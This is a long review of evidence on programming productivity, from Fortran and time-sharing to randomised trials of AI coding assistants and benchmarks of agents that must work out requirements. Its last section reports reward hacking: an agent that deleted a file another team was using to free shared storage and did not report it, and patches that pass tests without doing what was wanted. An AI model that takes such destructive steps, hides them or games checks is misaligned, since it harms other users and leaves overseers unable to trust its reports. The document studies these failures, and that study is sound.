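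Lutz Prechelt (2000), in *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages*, compared 80 programs that solved the same small problem, encoding telephone numbers as words. Writing the program in Perl, Python, Rexx or Tcl took no more than half the time it took in C, C++ or Java, and the code was about half the length. This fits Brooks's idea that programmers write roughly the same number of statements per hour in any language. But most of the C, C++ and Java programmers were students in an experiment, while the others were volunteers who reported their own times. The problem also came fully specified. A clinic writing a reminder program in a scripting language would still have to decide what the program should do, so its productivity on the whole job would less than double.

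Researchers have found it even harder to measure how languages affect quality. *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (Baishakhi Ray and colleagues, 2014) analysed 729 open-source projects and found modest associations between languages and defects. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Emery Berger and colleagues, 2019) largely failed to reproduce these results. After correcting problems in the data and statistics, it found a significant association with defects for only four languages, and those effects were tiny.

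Much of what programmers now gain from a language comes from its libraries, which are ready-made code written by other people. Luu sees no clear boundary between languages and libraries, because the same pattern-matching code might be sold as a product, offered as a free download or built into the language. Luu estimates that one plotting library makes charting at least twice as fast, even compared with other modern libraries.

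Brooks counted the benefits of sharing software differently, reasoning that having n users of a program effectively multiplies its developers' productivity by n. By that measure, a popular open-source library, which may have millions of users, is worth more than any language. But each user saves only the time they would have spent without it. The clinic's programmer gets a database and time-zone rules for free, but would never have written either for a reminder program.

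### Windows 2000

Programmers on a large team also spend time combining their changes. Luu describes how Microsoft did this while developing Windows 2000, which had about 30 million lines of code and about 5,000 people working on it, including 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers. Microsoft had no version control system (software that records and combines changes) that could handle that much code and also support branches, which are parallel versions for separate pieces of work. Teams simulated branches by copying all the code and later merging the copies by hand.

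Merging was so laborious that every change to the main copy needed special approval. The whole team could merge 100 changes on a good day, but none when the build team was busy repairing a version that would not compile. Even if every day had been good, each developer would have merged a change only once every 14 working days on average.

Luu estimates that better version control, better testing and faster machines could have sped up this work at least tenfold. The merge limit shows that a bottleneck outside coding can limit a large project. If Microsoft's developers had written code twice as fast, the team could still have merged only 100 changes a day, so the changes would have had to get bigger or wait longer. The limit does not establish Luu's estimate, because one merge could contain weeks of work and developers could keep writing code while they waited.

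Luu makes a similar argument about builds, in which a team compiles and tests the whole program. Brooks noted in 1995 that Microsoft built nightly while Bell Northern Research built weekly, and suggested that daily builds might be too much work. Many companies now build and test after every change, which Luu estimates should be at least twice as productive as building weekly for large projects. This estimate is also a judgement from experience, but it concerns accidental work that Brooks's list of promising tools left out.

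### Why lines per hour mislead

The 1957 Fortran job shows how counting lines can mislead. The programmer expected to write about 1,000 instructions in 24 hours by hand, or 42 lines an hour. With Fortran he wrote 47 lines in four hours, or 12 an hour. His lines per hour fell by more than two-thirds, but he finished the job in a sixth of the time he expected it to take by hand.

Counting machine instructions allows a fair comparison of productivity between programming methods only if each method needs about the same number of instructions for the same task. Function points, which score a program by features such as its inputs, outputs and files, depend less on the language, but they don't measure whether its users needed those features.

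Programs also get bigger as tools improve. *The Mythical Man-Month* cites two studies in which effort grew roughly with program size to the power of 1.5. If that held at every scale, a program 100 times as long would take 100^1.5 = 1,000 times as much work, so the team would write a tenth as many lines per hour. If a new tool then made every job ten times faster, and people responded by writing programs 100 times as long, lines per hour would stay the same even though any fixed task would take a tenth of the time.

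Productivity over time can therefore be measured on a fixed task or by the largest task that people can manage. According to the programmer James Hague, whom Luu cites, writing a spellchecker in the mid-1980s was a serious engineering problem because computers were so slow. Today a programmer can add an existing one to a program in minutes. That is an enormous gain on a fixed task, but it doesn't measure the gain across a programmer's work, little of which is adding spellcheckers.

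An early example of a programming language making a task feasible comes from AI research. Backus mentions a program for proving geometry theorems that its developers expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions, which they planned to generate by writing 3,000 to 4,800 Fortran statements. Some people who wrote programs of this kind felt that the task would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to deal with machine code. Comparing hours worked with and without Fortran can't capture that kind of gain.

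These histories can give very different totals, so any single figure for the whole period needs care. Purely as an illustration, suppose programmers became 1,000 times as productive at some task over 70 years. The annual growth factor would be

1000^(1/70) ≈ 1.10

which is about 10 percent a year, or a tenfold gain every 23 years. A tenfold gain in one decade takes about 26 percent a year. Programming could therefore have improved a thousandfold without ever improving tenfold within a decade.

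### Tenfold waves and a ten-thousandfold workforce

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives a much larger total in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He says that many waves of technology since the days of machine code have each raised productivity nearly tenfold, while employment in software engineering has grown roughly 10,000-fold. He cites no source for either number in the transcript.

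The measurements and estimates above are mostly well below ten:

| Tool | Gain | What was counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran | 4 | Cost per debugged instruction | One firm's records |
| High-level languages | 3 to 5 | Output per person-year | Cost handbook and Brooks's comparison of projects |
| Time-sharing | 1.2 | Working hours on small programs | Median of nine studies |
| Time-sharing | 2 | Hours per line of code | 51 Army tasks |
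| Scripting languages | 2 | Hours on one small program | Prechelt's comparison |
| Builds after every change | 2 | Overall productivity on large projects | Luu's estimate |

If Fortran multiplied productivity by 4, and time-sharing, scripting languages and frequent builds each doubled it, the combined gain would be 32-fold. Three waves of nearly tenfold gains would multiply it by almost 1,000. The 32-fold figure leaves out libraries, faster machines and other things, so it is not an estimate of the total gain. It may also count some savings twice, since several of these tools shortened debugging.

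In the talk, Narayanan also estimates that coding and debugging were only about one-third of software work before AI agents arrived, so eliminating them would make the whole 1.5 times as fast. An earlier wave could have brought a tenfold gain by speeding up coding alone only if coding took at least nine-tenths of the work at that time. It may have taken that much when people wrote raw machine code, but IBM's 1954 figures suggest a share closer to half or two-thirds of staff costs. Tenfold gains are more plausible as growth in what one programmer can attempt.

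The employment figure is about the right size. Backus counted some 60 sites equipped to use Fortran on the IBM 704, and 265 sites with the smaller IBM 650 that had requested a version of Fortran. If each site employed ten programmers, which is a guess, these sites had about 3,250 programmers in 1958. Industry estimates put the number of software developers today in the tens of millions. If there are 30 million, the number has grown about 9,000-fold since 1958, and the growth since the early 1950s would be larger.

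Better tools were only one cause of that growth. Computers also became far cheaper, so companies would have wanted much more software even if programming had stayed just as laborious. The history shows that making programmers ten times as productive doesn't necessarily mean the world will need a tenth as many. We can't tell from it how many programmers there would have been with worse tools, or how many programmers people will want to pay for if AI does more of the job.

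### Promises of programming without programmers

In its 1954 specification, IBM claimed that after an hour's course an average programmer could follow a procedure written in Fortran, and that Fortran would open its 704 computer to many more people. According to Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, Grace Hopper, an early compiler developer, encountered colleagues and managers who thought automatic programming was crazy and feared it would make programmers obsolete. Others objected that compiled programs would be slow. In a 1965 briefing, the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still beat COBOL, a language for business programs, but questioned how many such programmers an average site had or needed.

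Haldar writes that companies could train people without a technical background to be useful COBOL programmers in a few months. Knowledge of accounting or stock control became more valuable, and more job titles included the word "analyst" during the 1960s. The people who took up COBOL became programmers, and the occupation grew.

The promise returned with the "fourth-generation" languages of the 1980s, which generated reports and simple database applications from short descriptions. James Martin's 1982 book about such tools was titled *Application Development Without Programmers*. Spreadsheets came closest to fulfilling the promise. Brooks observed in 1986 that people were routinely using spreadsheets and simple databases for many jobs that would once have required a custom program. Many of them could not write a program but were good at solving new problems with the software they had.

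Earlier tools let people do a lot of work without professional programmers. A shopkeeper who keeps accounts in a spreadsheet doesn't need the kind of payroll programmer employed in 1960. Forecasters who expected programmers to have less work overall were wrong because they assumed that demand for software was fixed. They also overlooked that someone, either a programmer or the shopkeeper, still had to specify how the accounts should work.

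### What the record shows about programming

Brooks's claim about single tools fits the record. The largest measured gain in labour or cost was about fourfold, and the only measure that often fell tenfold was the elapsed time for Fortran programming. The record gives less support to his expectation that languages and environments would bring little further improvement. Scripting languages and better ways of combining changes came after 1986, and both seem to have helped a great deal, though the evidence for the second is mostly Luu's experience.

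These gains are a reasonable guide to the gains from a coding agent that implements a detailed specification, but not from one that also specifies and designs the software, because people still did both with the earlier tools. Fortran programmers still had to choose the numerical method, and the Windows 2000 team had version control but still had to decide what the system should do.

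## Controlled experiments with developers who use AI

The figures for Fortran and time-sharing came mostly from comparing different people on different jobs. AI coding tools have been tested in randomised trials, which randomly assign who may use the tool or on which tasks. This makes it much less likely that the AI users were better programmers or had easier work. The results still vary widely. In one trial developers took less than half as long with AI as without it, and in another they took 19 percent longer.

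### Autocomplete trials

In spring 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 professional programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as possible. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports that those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8 percent less time than those without it, a statistically significant difference. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the result of this two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature the review covers.

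An HTTP server is close to an ideal task for an AI coding tool. Public standards define how a server must behave, and programmers have written many servers before, so the developers had almost nothing to specify.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2026), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three experiments on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave Copilot to a random subset of its developers. The comparison lasted seven months at Microsoft and four at Accenture, according to DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity*, while the third company gave some teams access six weeks before others. Developers with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks, counted as pull requests, and less experienced developers gained more. The standard error of the overall estimate was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent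 confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent.

These two results are compatible. If coding and debugging take a third of the working time, as Narayanan estimates, and Copilot makes that third 2.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.23 for the whole job. Cui and colleagues measured 1.26, but their interval is wide enough to fit many other assumptions too.

A 2024 trial at Google, also on a single prescribed task, showed a smaller gain than the HTTP server trial. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that developers with AI were about 21 percent faster after adjusting for other factors. Across 96 developers, the raw averages were 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, according to *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German blogger's review of the trials. Thomas notes that the Google team considered its confidence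 interval large.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers described 246 tasks from those projects, and the researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used the editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

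Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists some possible causes of the extra time. Developers accepted less than 44 percent of the AI's code and spent 9 percent of their time cleaning it up. On the 71-minute task, that cleanup would take about six minutes, or roughly half of the extra time. The agent was also limited, and the developers supervised it step by step.

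The projects probably mattered as well. One participant, who writes at domenic.me, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. It has to match the behaviour of web standards and existing browsers, which is an example of what Brooks called conformity. Its maintainers already know many of these rules, but an AI tool has to find them or be told. The same 2026 paper describes a separate observational study of 19 developers using Cursor, where the main obstacle was that the agent lacked the developers' tacit knowledge, which is the same kind of knowledge as the receptionist's unwritten rule about leaving messages.

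### Felt and measured speed

METR's developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, even right after doing the work. *Dear Diary* (2024), a trial of AI coding tools in the workplace, found a similar gap between perception and measurement. Thomas reports that the trial followed 106 developers for three weeks and detected no change in their measured output or time, yet 84 percent reported positive changes in their daily work. Three weeks is short, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

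One possible explanation is that people judge speed partly by effort. Waiting for an agent and reading its output may feel easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. Less effort is a benefit, but it doesn't mean more work gets done. AI researchers could make the same mistake when they estimate in surveys how much faster AI makes them.

These results don't show that developers always overstate how much AI helps them. With better tools, the actual gain may now match the gain they perceive, and METR next tried to find out whether it does.

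### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and METR again randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

METR (2026) estimates that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

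The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and these were probably the people who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to join. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

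Suppose a developer has four tasks. Three take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and the fourth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 50 hours to 29, a saving of 42 percent. If the developer withholds the fourth task from the trial, the remaining tasks take 30 hours by hand and 27 with AI, so the measured saving is only 10 percent. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the fourth task never enters the trial.

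Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it was. Time is also hard to record when developers use agents, because they often work on something else while an agent runs. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers.

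Developers' refusal is, by itself, weak evidence that the tools speed up their work. They turned down paid work on tasks they had chosen, which suggests that they valued the tools highly, but the 2025 trial had already shown that experienced developers can like a tool that slows them down.

### Trials with coding agents and newer models

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page within 50 minutes. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code.

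All the students then had 20 minutes to add features using the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier no longer did much better than those who had used the chatbot, even though they started from more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the chatbot extended them better. The trial compares two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show how either compares with working alone.

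In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 participants, mostly students but also 14 professional developers, each do one small task with tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot and another without AI. The tasks were to build a program from given requirements or extend an existing one, with a limit of 75 minutes. The median score for completeness rose from 35 out of 100 without AI to 84 with it, while the median share of questions about the code that participants answered correctly fell from 100 percent to 87.5 percent. The researchers deliberately chose familiar subjects, such as games and wish lists, which language models handle well.

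In a trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers completed a prescribed task using a Python library that was new to them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who used AI were almost no faster, and that the difference was not statistically significant. PPC Land reports that the AI users averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library, against 67 percent for those who worked without AI. According to InfoQ, participants who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65 percent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40.

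The trial closest to research measured finished projects as well as tasks. Anthropic's economists gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). After six months, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. The free access lasted only two months, and 35 percent of the control group also used AI for analysis, compared with 42 percent of those given Claude Code. The effect of actually working with an agent could therefore be larger than 14 percent. Still, easier coding helps most with starting a project, and the extra projects will need interpretation and writing before they count as results.

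### Whether other people can maintain the code

An AI assistant that saves time today could leave the next programmer with more work. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) described a test of this before any data were collected. In the first phase, developers extend a program with or without AI. In the second, new developers each receive one of these programs at random and add features without AI. The time they take is used to measure how maintainable the code is.

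*Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of 151 participants, found no reliable evidence that developers worked faster or slower on code that others had written with AI assistance. Code quality improved somewhat when the original developer was a habitual AI user, but the original developer's proficiency in Java mattered more.

This is somewhat reassuring about AI assistants as developers used them before agents became common, when people still chose most of the design. It is weaker evidence about a program that an agent built from a one-sentence prompt, because perhaps nobody has ever understood that program's design.

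### Why the gains differ so much

The table converts the main results to a common scale, where 1 means no change and 2 means twice as fast or twice the output. Intervals are in brackets where available.

| Trial | Tool | Work | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | One prescribed program | 2.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Everyday work at three companies | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.46) |
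| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | Google's 2024 tools | One prescribed task | 1.2 |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with early-2025 models | Tasks from own projects | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, returning developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents | Tasks from own projects | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR, new developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents | Tasks from own projects | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
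| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | ChatGPT, Copilot and similar | Small prescribed tasks | 2.4 (ratio of median scores) |

If AI removes mostly accidental work, it should help most when somebody else has already written the specification. The two largest gains came from prescribed tasks. But Google's trial also prescribed the task, and its gain was no larger than in everyday work, while the junior engineers in Anthropic's trial gained almost nothing. Prescribed tasks are also usually small, new and similar to code in the models' training data, so the trials don't show how much of any gain came from the specification rather than from these other features.

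METR's trials also leave out some of the specification work. Developers had to describe each task before it was randomly assigned, so they did part of the work of deciding what to do before timing began. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests over months, which captures this time indirectly, because developers don't complete pull requests while they are in meetings about requirements.

Newer tools cannot explain the whole pattern, because autocomplete, an older kind of tool, produced one of the largest gains. They may explain the change between METR's two trials, in which returning developers did the same kind of work under nearly the same rules and went from 19 percent slower with AI to an estimated 18 percent faster. But those developers had also had more practice, and the second sample was more selective, so better tools are the most likely cause but not the only possible one.

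Developers' familiarity with the code is a plausible reason for the 2025 slowdown, since experts on a project have the least to gain from looking things up. The follow-up provides little support for this explanation. Its new developers came from smaller and less mature projects, where AI should have helped more, but their estimated gain was smaller. The intervals overlap, however. The evidence on general programming experience is also mixed. *Echoes of AI* notes that junior developers gained most in the study by Peng and colleagues, while senior developers gained most in Google's study.

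The type of task and the quality of the tool both seem to matter, but the trials are too few and too different to tell how much each contributes.

### What hours or days cannot reveal

A trial that ends when the code passes its tests cannot show whether the code was worth writing. A developer with AI might finish the clinic's reminder program in an hour and pass every test, but the first complaint about a shared phone might not arrive until three weeks later. Requests for changes, such as the flu-vaccination invitations, come even later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an observational study of projects that adopted Cursor, found that the gain in speed disappeared after two months while the code stayed more complex.

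Short trials can also miss gains. They compare times on a fixed list of tasks, but Luu objected that better tools change which tasks developers do. Some of the developers METR studied said they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents. A trial of individuals also cannot show whether a team releases more software. Demirer and colleagues examined that question using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers.

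### Separating specification from coding

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Logan Bennett and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the specification developers received. The trial, registered in August 2026, randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India to no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one. Each participant had two blocks of seven programming tasks and three and a half hours per block. One block gave the requirements as a formal specification, and the other gave them as a transcript of an interview with a non-technical client. The researchers predict that AI will help less when the requirements come from an interview. The registry lists no results yet.

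The interviews contain everything needed to pass the tests, so this trial measures how well people extract requirements that a client has already stated. It doesn't test whether they can discover a question that nobody has asked. The researchers also removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal specification. This reduces AI's measured advantage on formal specifications in particular, and could hide part of the difference the researchers are looking for.

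A trial could go further by giving every developer only the clinic's one-sentence request. An actor playing the clinic's manager would answer questions truthfully but volunteer nothing about shared phones or the nurse's cancellation screen. The researchers would randomly assign developers to four groups: no AI, AI only for specification and design, AI only for writing and testing code, or AI for everything. In the coding-only group, the agent would have to leave every open design question to the developer. Each developer would work until their program met a hidden list of the clinic's needs, and the researchers would record the hours of human work at each stage.

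Suppose the group without AI spends 20 hours on specification and design and 20 on coding. A second group uses AI only for coding, which cuts coding to 4 hours and the total to 24. A third uses AI only for specification and design, which cuts that work to 10 hours and the total to 30. By Amdahl's law, a group that uses AI for both should need 14 hours, a speedup of 2.9. If it needs 20 instead, the extra six hours have gone into work that neither use of AI creates alone, such as sorting out decisions that the developer never saw. A total below 14 hours would suggest that fast coding also helps with specification, as Brooks expected of prototypes.

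Three months later, the manager would ask for flu-vaccination invitations, and new developers would each add them to a randomly assigned program. To avoid METR's problem, the researchers would choose the projects themselves and pay developers enough to accept assignment to any of the four groups. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, 25 developers per group working 40 hours each would cost $600,000, not including the second phase. Even 100 developers might be too few, because programmers differ as much in speed as they did in the 1968 time-sharing experiment. Ideally, each developer would therefore do several projects under different conditions.

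## Whether AI can work out what software should do

Brooks considered specification the hardest part of building software, so his limit would matter much less if AI could do it. Researchers have begun to test this by giving coding agents incomplete requests. How well an agent can cope depends on why the request is incomplete, and there are three common reasons:

- The user knows a fact but did not mention it, like the receptionist's rule about leaving messages.
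- The user has not yet formed a wish. The clinic's manager may have no opinion on how early a reminder should go out until patients start missing appointments.
- People want different things. Doctors may want the text to name the department so that patients find the right floor, while patients may prefer a text that doesn't.

Nearly all the tests so far concern unmentioned facts. The computer scientist Mary Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, divides such knowledge into implicit and tacit. Implicit knowledge can in principle be inferred from other information, such as code and project notes. Tacit knowledge is undocumented, and the people who have it have often never put it into words. Shaw once visited a chemical plant where experienced operators noticed trouble early from a new smell or a change in sound as they walked around. When the company installed a central control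 room, it got less control than it expected, because operators sitting there could no longer smell or hear the plant. An agent could interview those operators at length without learning about the smells.

### Agents that question a client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the original conversations between client and freelancer and listed the requirements that mattered for delivery. The agent under test gets only an incomplete request and a folder of files. It can ask any number of questions of a simulated client, which is another AI model with access to the full list. It must then build the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every test.

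GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 67 of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63. The weakest of the nine models completed 39. To find out how much asking questions helped, the researchers ran two of the models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49 percent when it could, and 75 percent when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore closed about 62 percent of the gap between the first and last conditions. The model failed the other 25 percent of tasks even with the complete requirements, so those failures were in design or coding.

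The pass rates understate how well the agents do this, because one missed requirement fails the whole task. Each task has about five requirements, so an agent that met each one 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 0.92⁵ ≈ 66 percent of the tasks. A real client would probably ask for the missing piece instead of rejecting the job.

In other ways the test is easy. The instructions tell the agent to ask questions and mention subjects to ask about, such as the program's inputs and outputs. The simulated client has all the answers, and another model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. If the real client changed their mind, the list includes only the final version. The list cannot include a requirement that never came up in the original conversation, even indirectly, so an agent would lose no marks for missing something that the client and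 freelancer both forgot, such as shared phones.

### Agents that must notice the gap themselves

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they need to ask, whereas *SWE-Clar* measures what they learn when they already know they should. Annotators took 300 clear tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and added three to five obstacles to each. Some obstacles are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. Others are ambiguous instructions or contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. The agent has a tool for asking a simulated person questions but isn't told when to use it.

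The four models solved 67 to 85 percent of the software tasks when given full information, but only 1 to 9 percent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for more information. They found 24 to 36 percent of the obstacles, and missing even one means failing the task.

| Study | Model | Cannot ask | Can ask | Has full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
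| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks | GPT-5.4 | near 0 | 1% | 67% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 9% | 69% |

The models in the lower two rows are older, which probably explains some of the difference. The selection of obstacles explains more. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models that could not ask questions failed it at least 95 percent of the time, which excluded every task whose gaps an agent would usually have filled correctly by itself. The simulated person also replies "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about exactly the right thing, whereas a colleague would often guess what the agent was after. The results therefore show that early-2026 agents were bad at noticing gaps they could not fill, but they do not show how common such gaps are in ordinary work.

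Many of an agent's questions occur to it only once it is working, so having it list them all before it starts would not fully avoid the problem. Trinh and colleagues tried something close to this on the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. Joshi similarly found that design decisions take shape while somebody writes the code. In the real Upwork conversations, Li and colleagues found that on average 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so nearly a third came up later.

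Training may largely explain why agents seldom ask questions. Most coding benchmarks contain complete instructions, so guessing doesn't lower an agent's score. When Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with rewards for well-aimed questions, it found more of the obstacles, asked fewer useless questions and completed more tasks. The improvement carried over between software and database work. Developers can train larger models in the same way, so it is risky to forecast from the low scores in the table.

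The details that researchers remove from a problem may differ from those that people leave out themselves. *ClarEval* (2026) used a language model to rewrite clear problems in the vague, colloquial words of a non-technical user, and stored each lost detail, such as the sort order, as the reply to a matching question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 112 real software issues that experts had judged badly underspecified. In 65 percent of them, the writer had not said exactly what was going wrong, for example by leaving out the error message. The writer could often supply that in a minute if the agent asked.

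### What agents infer without asking

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) left the original requests unchanged and gave agents nobody to ask. They collected 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 open-source projects, then used the accepted solution and the discussion around it to list the details missing from each request, about 4.5 per task. In one example, a user complains that a program strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The user doesn't mention that the import of comma-separated files must stay the same, but a fix that changed both would be wrong.

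Agents solved 31.5 percent of the tasks on average, and the best combination of agent and model solved 49.7 percent. Zhou and colleagues attributed failure to a missed requirement in a quarter to almost half of all runs, depending on the combination. They assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong, which probably overstates the importance of requirements, the first stage. An agent that misread the request and also wrote bad code counts only as having misread the request.

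The agents usually understood the purpose and scope of a request. They did worse on how the project organises and names its code and on what its data structures mean. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, picked up only 42 percent of the points about code structure. In Brooks's terms, most of what the agents did worse on is conformity to what other people have built.

*SWE-Clar* roughly measures how much a model can infer about new software. Li and colleagues also tested the agents on what the client wanted, with half marks for partial answers. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 41 out of 100 before any contact with the client and 72 afterwards. It could therefore work out a good part of the requirements from the request and the files alone, but that was enough to complete only 6 percent of the tasks.

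AI can infer the intent behind software only if someone has left evidence of it. Peng and Wang (2025) argue in *Code Digital Twin* that the reasons for design decisions in large company systems are seldom written down, and that language models cannot reliably reconstruct them. Shaw describes several papers from a 2026 software architecture conference that used AI to recover a system's design from its code. They largely recovered the modules and the dependencies among them, but largely failed to recover the ideas behind that structure.

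Companies can write more down, though. Shaw mentions a commercial tool that pieces together a project's context from notes and conversations, provided it can read all the internal discussions. A company that records its meetings and keeps its chat messages turns some tacit knowledge into text that a model can search, but that text would still leave out what the operators can tell by smell.

### Passing the tests without doing what was wanted

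All these benchmarks use tests to decide whether an agent succeeded, but tests only partly specify what somebody wanted. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from issues that people had resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each task has some tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, and others that pass both before and after, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Bad patches can still pass these tests. Jackson and Meng (2026), in *challenges of AI-based software development*, cite a follow-up study of early results in which 31 percent of patches counted as correct only because the tests were incomplete.

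In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers weren't told which were which. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR treats that rate as the maximum and scores models relative to it. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

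Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Such a patch satisfies the person who reported the bug but not the people who will have to maintain the code. An agent could learn many of these standards by reading the project or from one round of review. METR gave the agents no chance to revise their work, and says that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of patches rejected may well be different now.

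Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30 percent of them are broken. Some tests require details that the request doesn't mention and nobody could reasonably infer, so an agent can understand the request perfectly and still fail. Others accept incomplete fixes. The pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

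An agent can also engage in reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published tests of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. It freed the space as requested, but presumably nobody wanted it to do so by deleting a file in use.

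How often agents cheat like this varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating in 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios itself, so rates in everyday use could be quite different. But such a wide range on the same scenarios suggests that how developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats.

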